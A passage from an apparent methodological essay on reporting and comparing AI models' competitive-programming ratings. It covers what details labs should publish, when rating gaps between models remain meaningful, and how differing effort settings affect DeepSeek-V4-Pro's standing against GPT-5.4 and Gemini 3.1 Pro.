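- each model's results against every opponent or on every problem
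- the exact version of the model, its effort setting, its tools and time, and how many attempts it had
- the rating from each complete rerun

The most useful item is the model's results against each opponent, which let a reader recalculate the rating, work out its standard error and see whether the model's level is within the anchors' range. Google DeepMind didn't explain how it calculated Gemini 3 Deep Think's Codeforces rating, so a reader can't complete even the second check.

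Many comparisons between models are still sound when a comparison with people fails. Ratings from one fit, with the same judge and rules, can show which of two models usually wins and by how much, if their intervals are far enough apart and their head-to-head results agree with the ratings. Model C's 200-point lead over B still predicts that C will score 76% against B, even if nobody can place either model on a human scale. Ratings from separate fits can't be compared this way, which is why Raychev and colleagues treat each AI judge's ratings as a separate arena.

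*DeepSeek-V4* also rates GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by the same method as V4-Pro. An error in the human scale would affect all three models similarly, so it is much less likely to change their order than to change V4-Pro's 23rd place. But the models ran at different effort settings, with V4-Pro at "Max", GPT-5.4 at "xHigh" and Gemini at "High". V4-Pro leads GPT-5.4 by only 38 points, and its rating fell by far more than that when DeepSeek lowered its effort.
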